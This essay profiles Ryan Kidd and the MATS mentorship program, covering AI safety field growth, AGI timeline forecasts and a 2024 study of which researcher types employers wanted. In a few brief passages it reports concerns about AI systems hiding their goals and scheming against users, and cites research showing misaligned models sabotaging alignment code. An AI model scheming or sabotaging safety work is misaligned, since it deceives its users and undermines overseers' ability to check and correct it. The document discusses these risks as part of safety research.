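# Ryan Kidd on MATS and the alignment talent pipeline (2024)

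## Ryan Kidd, MATS and the record of what he said in 2024

Ryan Kidd is an Australian physicist who runs MATS, a mentorship program for people who want to do research in AI safety. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Alignment is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Kidd works in field-building, which means enlarging a research field through training, funding and office space while other people do the research. In 2024 he argued publicly that AI safety was short of capable people and that very powerful AI might arrive before the field had grown enough. He proposed to address the shortage through apprenticeship under working researchers.

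Kidd began a PhD in physics at the University of Queensland in Brisbane in 2017. From 2018 to 2021, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also organized the university's group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a 2026 podcast interview, traces his change of direction to that movement and adds that he almost did not finish the doctorate. He did a little AI safety research along the way. He then found that newcomers had hardly any route into the field, as he told a Japanese audience in *Talk: AI safety fieldbuilding at MATS* (Kidd, 2024). He joined MATS in a five-person pilot round as a "scholar", as participants were then called (they are now "fellows"). He wanted the program to grow, so he joined its leadership team, and the earlier leaders left.

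Kidd was co-director from 2022 and became chief executive in 2026. His profile also lists him as a co-founder of MATS Research. By his own account he arrived as a scholar in someone else's pilot, so the title presumably refers to the organization and not to the first round of the program.

In 2023 Kidd also helped found the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety projects, and became a regrantor at Manifund, a funding platform that gives selected people a budget to pass on to projects they like. His budget was $50,000 in 2023 and $250,000 in 2024. So when Kidd says that the field needs more training programs, more offices and more money for both, he is describing things he runs or funds. He acknowledged a conflict of interest in one forum comment, where he endorsed the idea of an independent charity evaluator for AI safety and said he would fund it himself if the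 conflict were not so obvious.

### How the program worked

MATS began as SERI MATS. By November 2023, when Pour interviewed Kidd in *Accelerated training to become an AI safety researcher*, MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security.

Kidd places the program partway along what he calls a talent pipeline, the steps by which someone who has heard of AI risk becomes a working researcher. MATS looks for people who already understand the problem and tries to prepare them to work on it, rather than persuading people who have never thought about it. When the program was still called SERI MATS, Kidd wrote that the ideal applicant would have knowledge of alignment research equal to a standard introductory course, experience of technical research (preferably at postgraduate level) and a strong wish to make a career of alignment research.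 Most scholars in 2024 had a bachelor's or master's degree as their highest qualification, and most were men.

Candidates applied to particular research streams, each under one or more mentors, and each stream chose its own fellows. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five rounds of applications, dates the first centralized review to the summer of 2026. For that round, MATS asked for a general application that took an hour or two, then gave the more promising candidates some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentor. The standard for admission also seems to have risen. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd in January 2026 for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, came away with the impression that applicants now need a finished piece of research to have a realistic chance.

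Each successful applicant, or scholar, worked on a research project as an apprentice to a mentor, an established researcher with their own agenda. Kidd explained why in a reply to Arb, a research group that had published an assessment touching on MATS. He wrote that researchers take a long time to develop and that many people drop out along the way. Much of what a good researcher knows is also "illegible", meaning hard to write down, so a beginner has to learn it by working with someone who has it. Few people can teach this way, and it is hard to become one of them.

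If that is right, the supply of mentors limits how many scholars MATS can train, and the program has to make mentoring worth a busy researcher's time. Kidd said in his 2024 talk that mentors get research assistance, a stream of people they might hire, management practice, and help expanding their projects. The argument for apprenticeship is plausible, and doctoral training works in a similar way in most sciences. But the argument is based on how research skill seems to spread, and Kidd did not compare apprentices with people who learned some other way.

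MATS did not require its mentors to agree. In 2024 its scholars worked on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), evaluations (tests of what a model can do and is inclined to do) and control (ways to use a model safely without being sure it is trustworthy). Others worked on governance, cooperation between AI systems, or getting models to reflect human values. Talking to Labenz, Kidd compared the program to an index fund, which buys a little of everything because its managers do not claim to know which stock will win. He added that he prefers not to hold loud opinions about how AI will develop. That is a sensible position for someone who hosts dozens of mentors with conflicting theories, but it is hard to infer much from MATS projects about what Kidd himself expects to work.

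MATS supplemented the apprenticeship with training, practical support and the company of other scholars. Kidd described these only briefly in 2024, but later calls for applications give more detail. For the twelve-week program of summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, housing, meals, travel and a research manager, who is a member of staff separate from the mentor. In the reply to Arb, Kidd counted community and curriculum among the things that help a beginner substantially. He contrasted the program with what he took to be the usual alternative, in which a junior researcher moves to a city like Berkeley and hopes that a mentor answers their emails.

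Some participants stay on after the main program ends. The summer 2026 program had an optional extension of six months or more, according to a copy of the program page at Longterm Wiki. Participants then look for work. Kidd said that in 2024 MATS was aiming to produce good hires for the safety teams at AI companies, people able to lead research, and founders of new organizations. Several former scholars had by then joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, where one was head of autonomous systems.

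### Size and acceptance rates

By June 2024 MATS had supported 213 scholars and 47 mentors. It was moving to two rounds a year of about 90 scholars each. That would make about 180 scholars a year, nearly as many as it had supported since the pilot.

Growth continued at about that pace. The call for the summer 2026 program, which closed in January 2026, lists a total of 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors. The number of people who had been through MATS had therefore doubled in about a year and a half. The summer 2026 round had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That autumn, MATS went from two rounds a year to three and added tracks in biosecurity and field-building. The first autumn round ended on December 4, 2026. The next begins in January 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London, and MATS is paying its fellows $6,400 a month.

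Kidd gave two different acceptance rates for MATS around 2024. In his June 2024 talk he gave 7% for the latest round and attributed the low figure to the number of applicants. In his reply to Arb he gave about 15%. He wrote that reply while MATS's study of its alumni was still "forthcoming", so it dates from 2024 at the latest. The simplest explanation is that the two rates describe different rounds and that applications had risen faster than places. By the summer of 2026 about 2,200 people were applying for those 120 places, which implies an acceptance rate of between 5% and 6%.

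MATS's low acceptance rate shows that far more people want this kind of training than the program can take. It is weak evidence of quality, since a program can lower its rate by advertising more widely. Kidd said that many of the rejected applicants were already very proficient researchers or engineers.

### What survives from 2024

In *Talks & Presentations*, Kidd lists only two appearances for 2024, both talks. He spoke on April 5 at the Technical AI Safety Conference in Tokyo and on June 13 for the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese organization that promotes alignment research.

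A long interview would be more useful than either, but none with Kidd has turned up on *The Inside View*, Michaël Trazzi's podcast about existential risk from AI and an obvious place to look. Kidd is not the guest on any of the six episodes released between January 22 and August 23, 2024, the last date in the podcast's feed, and his own list has no such interview. The two may still have recorded something, because in August 2024 Trazzi was planning to film interviews with AI safety workers in San Francisco that autumn, and many of his videos never go into the podcast feed. Kidd did help pay for Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Kidd's Manifund account shows $6,000 for the film, and Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem* adds $4,000 from a grant he had made to another of Trazzi's projects.

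The ALIGN talk is therefore the fullest statement of Kidd's views from that year. Ryuichi Maruyama of ALIGN invited him, and he spoke by video from FAR Labs, an AI safety office in Berkeley. Kidd posted a lightly edited transcript ten days later.

He began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. He went through forecasts of when it might arrive, what it might do to the economy, and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. He then turned to the size of the AI safety field and argued that a shortage of people was holding it back.

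In what he called an interlude, Kidd then described three possible futures from a report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the first, private companies build AGI soon and governments step in because it has become a matter of national security. In the second, governments take over the work, and the urgent task is to build international coalitions that can head off an arms race. The third is an "AGI winter", in which major advances are delayed by more than ten years, leaving time for slow, ambitious work on AI systems with strong safety guarantees, such as the research at Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal. Kidd did not say which future he expected. Each calls for different research, which partly explains why a program like MATS would want to support a range of approaches.

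The rest of the talk was about what scholars, mentors and the wider field each need, and how MATS tries to supply it. In the questions afterward, Maruyama asked what a young organization like ALIGN should do if AGI might come as early as 2027. Kidd wanted Japan's AI Safety Institute to work with other countries to slow progress toward AGI and to write treaties. MATS had no scholars from Japan at the time, and he also suggested introductory courses in Japanese and a physical office where researchers could meet. Maruyama replied that Japan's difficulty came earlier in the pipeline, because few people there were highly interested in alignment. This was a fair point, since MATS selects from people who are already informed and can do little for a country that does not yet have many of them.

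Neither Kidd nor anyone in the audience raised the question of whether MATS works or whether the field is short of people. In the note above the transcript, he regretted not having had time for "rebuttals and counter-rebuttals" to the thinking behind the program, and left them for another occasion. He also moved quickly through other people's charts, including one, about the size of research efforts, that he said he did not fully agree with. The talk is therefore much better evidence of what Kidd believed in June 2024 than of how well he could defend it.

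The other main document from that year, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, has a narrower subject. Kidd wrote the report with colleagues at MATS, drawing on interviews with 31 prominent people in the field about whom they wanted to hire. He used its findings in a few sentences of the ALIGN talk.

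## Kidd's argument that the field is growing too slowly

Kidd covered the central argument of his ALIGN talk in a few minutes, mostly with charts. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI may arrive around 2031, and "transformative" AI around 2039.
2. AI of that kind may cause a catastrophe.
3. Making it safe may be as hard as the Apollo program, which would take about 90,000 scientists and engineers.
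4. The AI safety field is growing by 28% a year.
5. The field will therefore be far too small when AGI arrives.

The 2031 date was the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. The forecast was for a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a model car. The same system must also score at least 75% on every subject of a broad exam called MMLU, with an average of 90%, and solve 90% of the problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, on the first attempt. Kidd thought such a system could perhaps automate most jobs people can do from home. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that raises economic growth to 20–30% a year, about ten times the usual rate.

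### The growth calculation

Kidd did not give the size of the field in the talk, so checking his conclusion requires a starting figure from elsewhere. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. The 28% probably comes from McAleese too, since he recalled in a comment on a later forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that his 2022 model had the number of technical researchers rising by 28% a year.

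If the field grew 28% a year from 400 people in 2022, it would have 400 × 1.28ⁿ people after n years. That is about 660 in 2024, 3,700 in 2031 and 26,600 in 2039. Reaching 90,000 requires 225-fold growth, which would take about 22 years, until 2044. Kidd's conclusion follows from his numbers, because 2044 is 13 years after his date for AGI (2031) and five years after his date for transformative AI (2039).

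Later estimates of the field's size are higher. McAleese's 2025 count was 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, in full-time equivalents. In a more recent forum comment, Kidd put the field at 2,000 to 4,000. McAleese counted people at organizations known for AI safety work, and he suspected that safety research in universities had grown faster, so his totals are probably too low. Growth estimates also vary. Kidd cited about 25% a year in January 2026, while *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), an essay by a researcher who worked on AI control at MATS, uses 20%, with 50% as a hypothetical.

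| Starting figure | Yearly growth | Size in 2031 | Size in 2039 | Reaches 90,000 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 in 2022 | 28% | 3,700 | 26,600 | 2044 |
| 1,100 in 2025 | 20% | 3,300 | 14,100 | 2049 |
| 1,100 in 2025 | 28% | 4,800 | 34,900 | 2043 |
| 1,100 in 2025 | 50% | 12,500 | 321,000 | 2036 |
| 4,000 in 2026 | 28% | 13,700 | 99,000 | 2039 |

When the field would reach 90,000 depends much more on its growth rate than on the starting figure, at least over a decade or two. At 28% a year, doubling the starting figure brings the date forward by less than three years. To reach 90,000 by 2031, the field would have had to double every year from 2024, which no one has suggested is possible. To reach it by 2039, growth of about 39% a year would have been enough. That rate is not far-fetched, since Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year.

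So the claim that the field will be too small is robust for 2031 but fragile for 2039. The gap between applications and jobs also suggests that enough people are willing to join the field, but that it has trouble absorbing them. Kidd attributes this to high hiring standards and a shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers, while *How hard a problem is alignment* attributes it to a shortage of money, which would be easier to fix.

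### Is AI safety as hard as Apollo?

All of this depends on the target of 90,000, which came from the chart that Kidd did not fully agree with. The comparison seems to come from a diagram by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. It ranks how hard alignment might be, from trivial, through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP (a problem in theoretical computer science), to impossible.

*How hard a problem is alignment* puts numbers on this scale in person-years, where one person-year is one person working full-time for a year. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took 3.3 to 3.7 million, and that AI safety has had 3,600 to 27,000 so far. These estimates came from language models, two of which gave ranges for AI safety that hardly overlapped, so the figures are useful mainly as orders of magnitude.

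The essay then compares what each field had achieved after the same amount of work. Rocketry was at the stage it reached between 1945 and 1954, when engineers were testing missiles that flew about 200 miles and most informed people thought a Moon landing was decades away. Steam safety was further along. On the lowest estimate, its engineers already had the safety valve and much of the theory, but most of the detailed work was still to do. The author considers alignment harder than steam engine safety and probably easier than Apollo, and guesses, admittedly from gut feeling, that 10% to 20% of the work is done.

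Kidd's growth path looks better when measured in person-years. At 28% growth from 2022 onward, the field would accumulate about 13,000 person-years by 2031 and a little over 100,000 by 2039. Ordinary growth might be enough if alignment is closer to the steam engine, though perhaps not by 2031, but if it is closer to Apollo, even the fastest growth in the table falls well short by 2039.

Apollo is also a poor example of steady growth. By the essay's estimates, American rocketry used around 100,000 person-years between 1945 and 1960, and more than three million between 1958 and 1972. The increase happened because the government decided to pay for it. A government that saw alignment as a national priority could move experienced engineers into the field much faster than 28% a year. A forecast based on the field's past growth leaves out that possibility.

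The comparison with P versus NP supports Kidd's argument less well. By the same rough method, mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into the problem, and few people are able to work on it at all. If alignment needs an insight of that kind, adding thousands of competent researchers would do little and might even slow progress, since someone has to supervise them. Kidd could reply that nobody knows in advance who will have the insight, so a larger pool improves the odds of finding that person. He told ALIGN that MATS searches widely and selects only the best. But that is an argument for a wide search, and it does not depend on a figure like 90,000.

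### Danger and dates

Kidd's estimate of the danger also came from Metaculus, where forecasters gave AI a 9% chance of killing at least 95% of humanity by 2100, compared with 1% for bioengineering. He also showed estimates by well-known researchers and executives that ranged from 10% to more than 99%, and warned that the list might overrepresent people with high estimates. It is hard to put much trust in the 9%, because forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. But even a 1% chance would seem to justify having more than a few thousand people work on the problem.

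By January 2026, Kidd thought the world was in a better position than many people had predicted. AI systems could already do useful work, and he was fairly confident that they were not yet scheming effectively against their users. His main fear was still that later systems might acquire goals of their own and hide them.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed since the talk, and they disagree more than ever. Kidd knew in 2024 that 2031 was an early date. Metaculus forecasts had long centered on 2050, and forecasts combined by the research group Epoch gave a date after 2040. He preferred 2031 because the Metaculus median had become much earlier since Epoch's work. In October 2025 the median on Anthony's question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), was June 2033. Kidd adopted 2033 as his central estimate in January 2026, with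 a 20% chance of AGI by 2028, and said he would not bet against 2030. He also thought one could ignore most of the question's requirements and look only at the Turing test. By July 2026 the Metaculus median was November 2030.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on scoring AGI forecasts, reports that an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a later median date of 2050. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That explains some of the gap with Metaculus, but probably not twenty years of it.

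The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved furthest in the other direction. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast Kidd had shown to ALIGN, gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

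Then METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making research 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

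This forecast relies heavily on one evaluation of one company and was published in a hurry. But Todd (2026) gives a reason to take the early dates more seriously than the late ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The results cover a short period and do not test anyone's date for AGI. Still, Kidd's 2031 date no longer looks alarmist, and it may have been too late.

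### Training people against a deadline

Kidd's argument poses a problem for a training program, since he says new people take a long time to become useful. The sooner AGI arrives, the more urgently the field needs them, but the less time they have to reach that point.

In the three futures Kidd described in his talk, the priorities depend heavily on when AGI arrives. *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, the slides for the talk, matches each future to the work it calls for. If private companies build AGI soon, the priorities are governance, evaluations, information security and the companies' own safety teams. If governments take over, the priorities are international coalitions and open-source alignment research. If AGI is delayed for a long time, "provably safe" AI is added to all of these.

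Growth helps most if AGI is delayed. At 28% a year, the field grows twelvefold in ten years. But even if AGI slipped from 2031 to 2041, a field that began with 400 people in 2022 would have only about 44,000, half of Kidd's Apollo figure. If AGI arrives in 2027, the field will have only about 1,400 people at the same growth rate, and roughly half of them will have had three years or less to learn the work.

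Kidd had offered newcomers a way to think about this in his 2023 post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that makes some quantity largest. He had noticed people coming to believe that AGI was close and dropping everything to work on projects that could pay off quickly, often without the skills to contribute much. He suggested an exercise instead:

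1. Write down how likely AGI is in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. For each year, write the plan you would follow if you were certain of that date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and work toward the plan with the highest result.

Suppose a student gives the three dates probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and expects the matching plans to do 1, 3 and 6 units of good. Multiplying each probability by the matching amount of good gives 0.4, 1.05 and 1.5, so the student should prepare for 2042, perhaps by taking a PhD, even though it is the least likely date.

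The method is flawed because it credits each plan only if its own date turns out to be right. A plan for 2032 would usually do some good in 2042 as well, and a full calculation would add up what each plan achieves across all three dates. Kidd allowed for this informally by putting "~" ("approximately") in the title and advising cautious people to blend their plans. He also warned against adjusting the probabilities to justify a favored plan. He wrote the post in half an hour, and it works better as a prompt for thinking than as a decision rule.

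Readers found more serious problems with the inputs. One replied that people overestimate how long it takes to become useful, and that some had made real contributions within their first year, though usually with a background in machine learning. Another pointed out that people's timelines kept getting shorter, so planners should expect them to shorten again. A third, who expected AGI within five years, asked why the exercise did not use 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd answered that his dates reflected community opinion and that anyone could choose others.

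The objection about shrinking timelines has held up. Someone who began a four-year PhD in 2023 because of this exercise would finish in 2027, the year Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake human researchers.

People in the field still disagree about which dates to plan for. A reply to the forum post *Broad timelines* argues that most people should focus on short timelines, because those futures are more dangerous, fewer people are preparing for them, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. The philosopher Toby Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038. In an interview summarized by Wiblin, he favors preparing for early AI while also building institutions and technical approaches that may take many years. Kidd's view in January 2026 was close to a compromise, since he kept 2033 as his central estimate but wanted people to worry most about earlier dates.

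### When AI does the research

A superhuman AI researcher could make Kidd's headcount irrelevant. Companies can run many copies of a model at once, so the equivalent of 90,000 researchers might appear within months, long before any program could train that many people. Kidd recognizes this possibility. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the field's main strategy, judged by money and people, was to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up the rest of AI development. He suggested that such systems might compress decades of technical work into a short period. If so, the job of running experiments will probably be gone before someone who needs five years of training is ready to do it.

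Automation probably makes some people more valuable. Teams that make AI more powerful will have the same automated researchers, so safety work will advance relative to theirs only if people direct enough of that labor toward it. Someone also has to check the results. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares trusting an imperfectly aligned system to solve alignment with asking what may be a fox to design a hen-house, and researchers have already shown misaligned models sabotaging code meant for alignment research. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher compares AI working alone with people working alone, so people and AI together might still do better than either.

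Kidd added that even slow, ambitious ideas are worth developing now, because AI systems will need promising research directions to carry forward. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* likewise argues against leaving safety work to the final period before AGI. It rejects the argument that researchers at that stage will obviously be better placed because they will know more about how AGI works.

The reasons for wanting more people apply mainly to those who can judge and direct research, and beginners usually can't do either. So automation probably raises the value of experienced researchers who could switch fields within months, and lowers the value of students who are years from independence. An apprenticeship of a few months suits this situation better than a doctorate. Even so, a scholar who starts at MATS in January 2027 and completes the three-month program and a six-month extension would finish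 that autumn, while in the simplest model used by Lifland and colleagues, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in July or September.

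## Which kinds of people AI safety teams lack

Kidd told ALIGN that AI safety needed three kinds of people, and that the most common need was for "iterators", who make progress by running experiments. This came from the MATS study of hiring needs, which he had managed and edited. His colleagues held its 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts, and promised all of them anonymity. That May, yams, Jones and colleagues, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, merged the interviews into one account of whom employers wanted. (The first author goes by a forum username.)

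The project began as a check on a common claim in the field that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders. The interviewers found that this applied mostly to medium-sized organizations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than original ideas.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

A connector forms new research directions by linking theory to experiment. Kidd's slides list Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner as examples. Most connectors can run experiments themselves, but they use their own theories to decide which ones are worth running, rather than following what the rest of the field finds promising.

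An iterator advances an existing direction by running experiments quickly and using each result to choose the next. The slides list Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks as examples. Kidd means someone more independent than a technician. In a February 2026 interview with Jacob Haimes for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, he said he had been an iterator himself as a physicist. He came up with new hypotheses and tested them within established theories, without trying to invent a new kind of physics.

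An amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but contributes mainly by managing people and projects. Kidd's examples are Bill Zito, Oliver Zhang, Emma Abele and Chris Akin. Zhang co-founded MATS and then left to start the Center for AI Safety with Hendrycks, so the center began with an amplifier and an iterator. Kidd also leans toward being an amplifier.

The categories are rough, and experienced researchers often fit more than one. Kidd considers Turner very good at both connecting and iterating.

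### What employers wanted in 2024

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a long backlog of experiments and too few people to run them. They also needed excellent programmers, because a mediocre one can be overwhelmed by a codebase the size of OpenAI's.

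An organization with fewer than ten people usually exists to pursue one connector's idea, so it has little use for a second connector. Its founders can generally manage the team themselves, and it rarely has money to spare for a manager. Going without one stops working at around 20 people. Several interviewees at growing organizations said that applicants with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. These interviewees preferred applicants who would work well with the existing leaders, even if those applicants had fewer ideas of their own.

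The ranking for independent research is less well supported because it comes from funders. They reported plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new ones. Yams and colleagues inferred from this that funders would prefer iterators. Independent researchers might have given a different ranking. Academics also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than the companies and small organizations did, especially people who could relate current AI systems to older research. The study left out governance organizations because it had too few interviews with them.

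A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for large companies. The team considered managers its most important hires, and the commenter thought the study also undervalued research engineers, who build the tools that large experiments require. In reply, yams said that each additional manager lets a company take on five to ten iterators, so a company can need managers urgently and still need more iterators in total.

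This is a sensible way for a training program to decide how many of each to train, but it makes the ranking roughly a headcount, which is less useful to someone choosing a career. If a team can't grow until it finds a manager, that manager is worth between 2.5 and 5 other employees by yams's estimate.

### How each type develops

Iterators are the easiest to train. Someone with proven technical ability can become useful fairly quickly if they have a problem to work on and a supportive community, although people from outside the field may need six months or more of preparation. According to the study, iterators are also easy to recognize by the number of papers they have written or their speed on a coding test. One reader objected that applicants can game both measures, and Kidd agreed that MATS should not rely on them too heavily.

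Amplifiers learn mostly in ordinary jobs, and the study suggested that AI safety might not need to train them at all. But it also found that too few were entering the field to meet demand. The most likely explanation is that few of the many good managers can follow AI research.

Connectors take the longest to develop. Interviewees thought that besides reading and experiments, connectors need regular argument with experienced researchers, who are busy and often work in places that newcomers can't easily enter. Beginners contribute little while they learn. Potential connectors are also hard to identify, and most interviewees thought it took several experts talking to a candidate over weeks. Kidd once asked Shlegeris how he would produce more people like himself. Shlegeris suggested reading game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology, but at MATS he mostly trains iterators.

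MATS concluded that its own program should favor iterators, avoid screening out amplifiers, and give connectors time and good company without judging them on early results. Its research phase lasted only ten weeks, so it relied heavily on choosing people who were already "90 percent of the way there".

### Hiring demand and what the problem needs

MATS did not choose its interviewees at random, and it did not publish transcripts or how many people gave each answer. With 31 interviews spread over companies, nonprofits, universities and funders, some rows of the table may come from a handful of conversations. MATS also had a stake in the result, because it mostly trains iterators and found that employers wanted them. But it also found strong demand for amplifiers, whom it did little to train, and employers presumably know which jobs they are struggling to fill. The study is decent evidence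 about hiring in early 2024 but weak evidence about later years, because the interviewees' predictions did not agree.

The more serious objection is that employers' demand may be a poor guide to what would make AI safe. One reader compared asking existing organizations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MATS mentor that summer according to Kidd's slides, argued that most of the field was working where progress was easy to see, whether or not the solution lay there. He thought talented newcomers could help most by bringing ideas from outside the current approaches, and that a report on "talent needs" would discourage them from trying.

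Another commenter imagined a field with 10,000 people working on interpretability and ten on the theoretical foundations of agency. Nearly all the jobs and money would be in interpretability, and nearly everyone would sincerely recommend it, whether or not it was the right approach. The example is extreme, but it shows how a field's hiring needs can simply reflect its past hiring.

Kidd replied that the study described the jobs and grants that existed and made no claim about which should exist. MATS changed the title to make this clearer, and added to a footnote that there were few opportunities in theoretical work outside the current paradigm. Kidd also doubted that sending newcomers into such work would help them, given how few mentors, jobs and grants were available there. He offered to consider funding exploratory PhDs.

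This is a fair defense of the study as a description, but MATS also used the study to decide whom to train, so it matters whether the market is right. A better defense came from yams, who recalled interviewees asking for roughly 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers and one or two connectors. On that account, each research direction could take on more than a hundred iterators if it had the managers and the money. The advice was also meant to be temporary, to hold for "at least a few months".

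Haimes raised the same worry in 2026, quoting a friend who thought the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd answered that the connectors he talked to, including people who run labs, already had more ideas than they could test. He asked how people who reject every current idea would recognize a good one. In a comment collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, he adds that new directions often emerge while people are iterating on old ones. His question is hard for the critics to answer, but the connectors' testimony is less persuasive, because someone who runs a lab to pursue their own idea will want help with it more than they want a rival idea.

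### What changed by 2026

Kidd told Haimes that amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" of field-building. He compared them to technical program managers in software, who rarely write code but have to understand the people who do. MATS was hiring only 2% to 3% of applicants to its operations team, so he did not think the field lacked applicants for support jobs in general. The gap was between operations and research, and no program yet trained people to fill it. Haimes suggested that stigma was part of the problem, and Kidd agreed that the field gives researchers far more status than anyone else. When Kidd called amplifiers the dominant need at organizations of 10 to 30 people, he was repeating the 2024 result.

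In January 2026, *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, described research management as a substantial bottleneck. The job requires some familiarity with AI safety research, management experience and skill with people, and people who care about the problem usually want to do the research themselves. But a research manager need not be a great researcher, and 80,000 Hours encourages project managers and executive coaches to apply. The article also reports a shortage of executives who have run teams of 30 or more. It is only partly independent support for Kidd's view because it draws on a conversation with him, although 80,000 Hours had heard similar things from other leaders.

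The best new evidence comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS conducted in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so employers hire people who need almost no supervision, relying on references from colleagues they trust. This makes programs like MATS valuable as extended trials. Some employers found three months too short to tell who could work independently, while others wanted four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people.

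In late 2025, employers still wanted iterators and increasingly needed amplifiers, particularly in governance. Their expectations about connectors had changed most. Few organizations wanted connectors in 2024, but a majority of the technical organizations now expected them to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

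Teichman's interviewees reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. Labenz, introducing Kidd on The Cognitive Revolution, suggested that the same tools lower the engineering barrier to AI research. Both could be true, and it may be getting easier to run experiments but harder to get hired for that skill.

The two sets of interviews are not a controlled comparison, because MATS spoke to a different mix of people the second time. Teichman also did not formally check how well the 2024 findings had held up. His impression was that the three types were still useful, but that companies were starting to want people who mixed the connector and iterator types, or at least iterators with exceptional judgment about what to try next.

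If he is right, Benson-Tilsen's objection looks stronger than it did in 2024. Connectors take a long time to develop, so a field that wants them by late 2027 should have been training more of them when MATS decided to favor iterators. MATS expected experienced iterators to grow into many of those jobs, though it is unclear how often they do. In a discussion under his 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd acknowledged that strong connectors seemed to make up a smaller share of each MATS cohort than before, but he thought their total number had generally risen as the program grew.

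### The case for founders

Kidd's essay is about people who start organizations. He reported that applications from mentors were growing by 50% a year, twice as fast as the field. He wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At its current rate of 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, which seems achievable, but a hundredfold would take 78%. Kidd concluded that the main constraint was a lack of founders and training programs to put the applicants to work.

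Kidd blamed the shortage partly on temperament, since the cautious, skeptical people who worry most about AI seldom start companies. He also blamed incentives, because researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to the offices where funders spend time than founders do. He added that funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations. His remedies included more incubators, grants reserved for new organizations, and more interviews with founders on popular podcasts. He acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest and called the essay a set of "hot takes" with less support than he would like.

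One critic replied that if the aim was to employ more people, large organizations such as Anthropic could already hire them. The critic thought good founders needed their own understanding of the problem, ideally developed in public writing. Young people urged to start something "in AI safety" would, the critic thought, probably end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such startups, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. The critic said selling training environments had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more such startups would follow.

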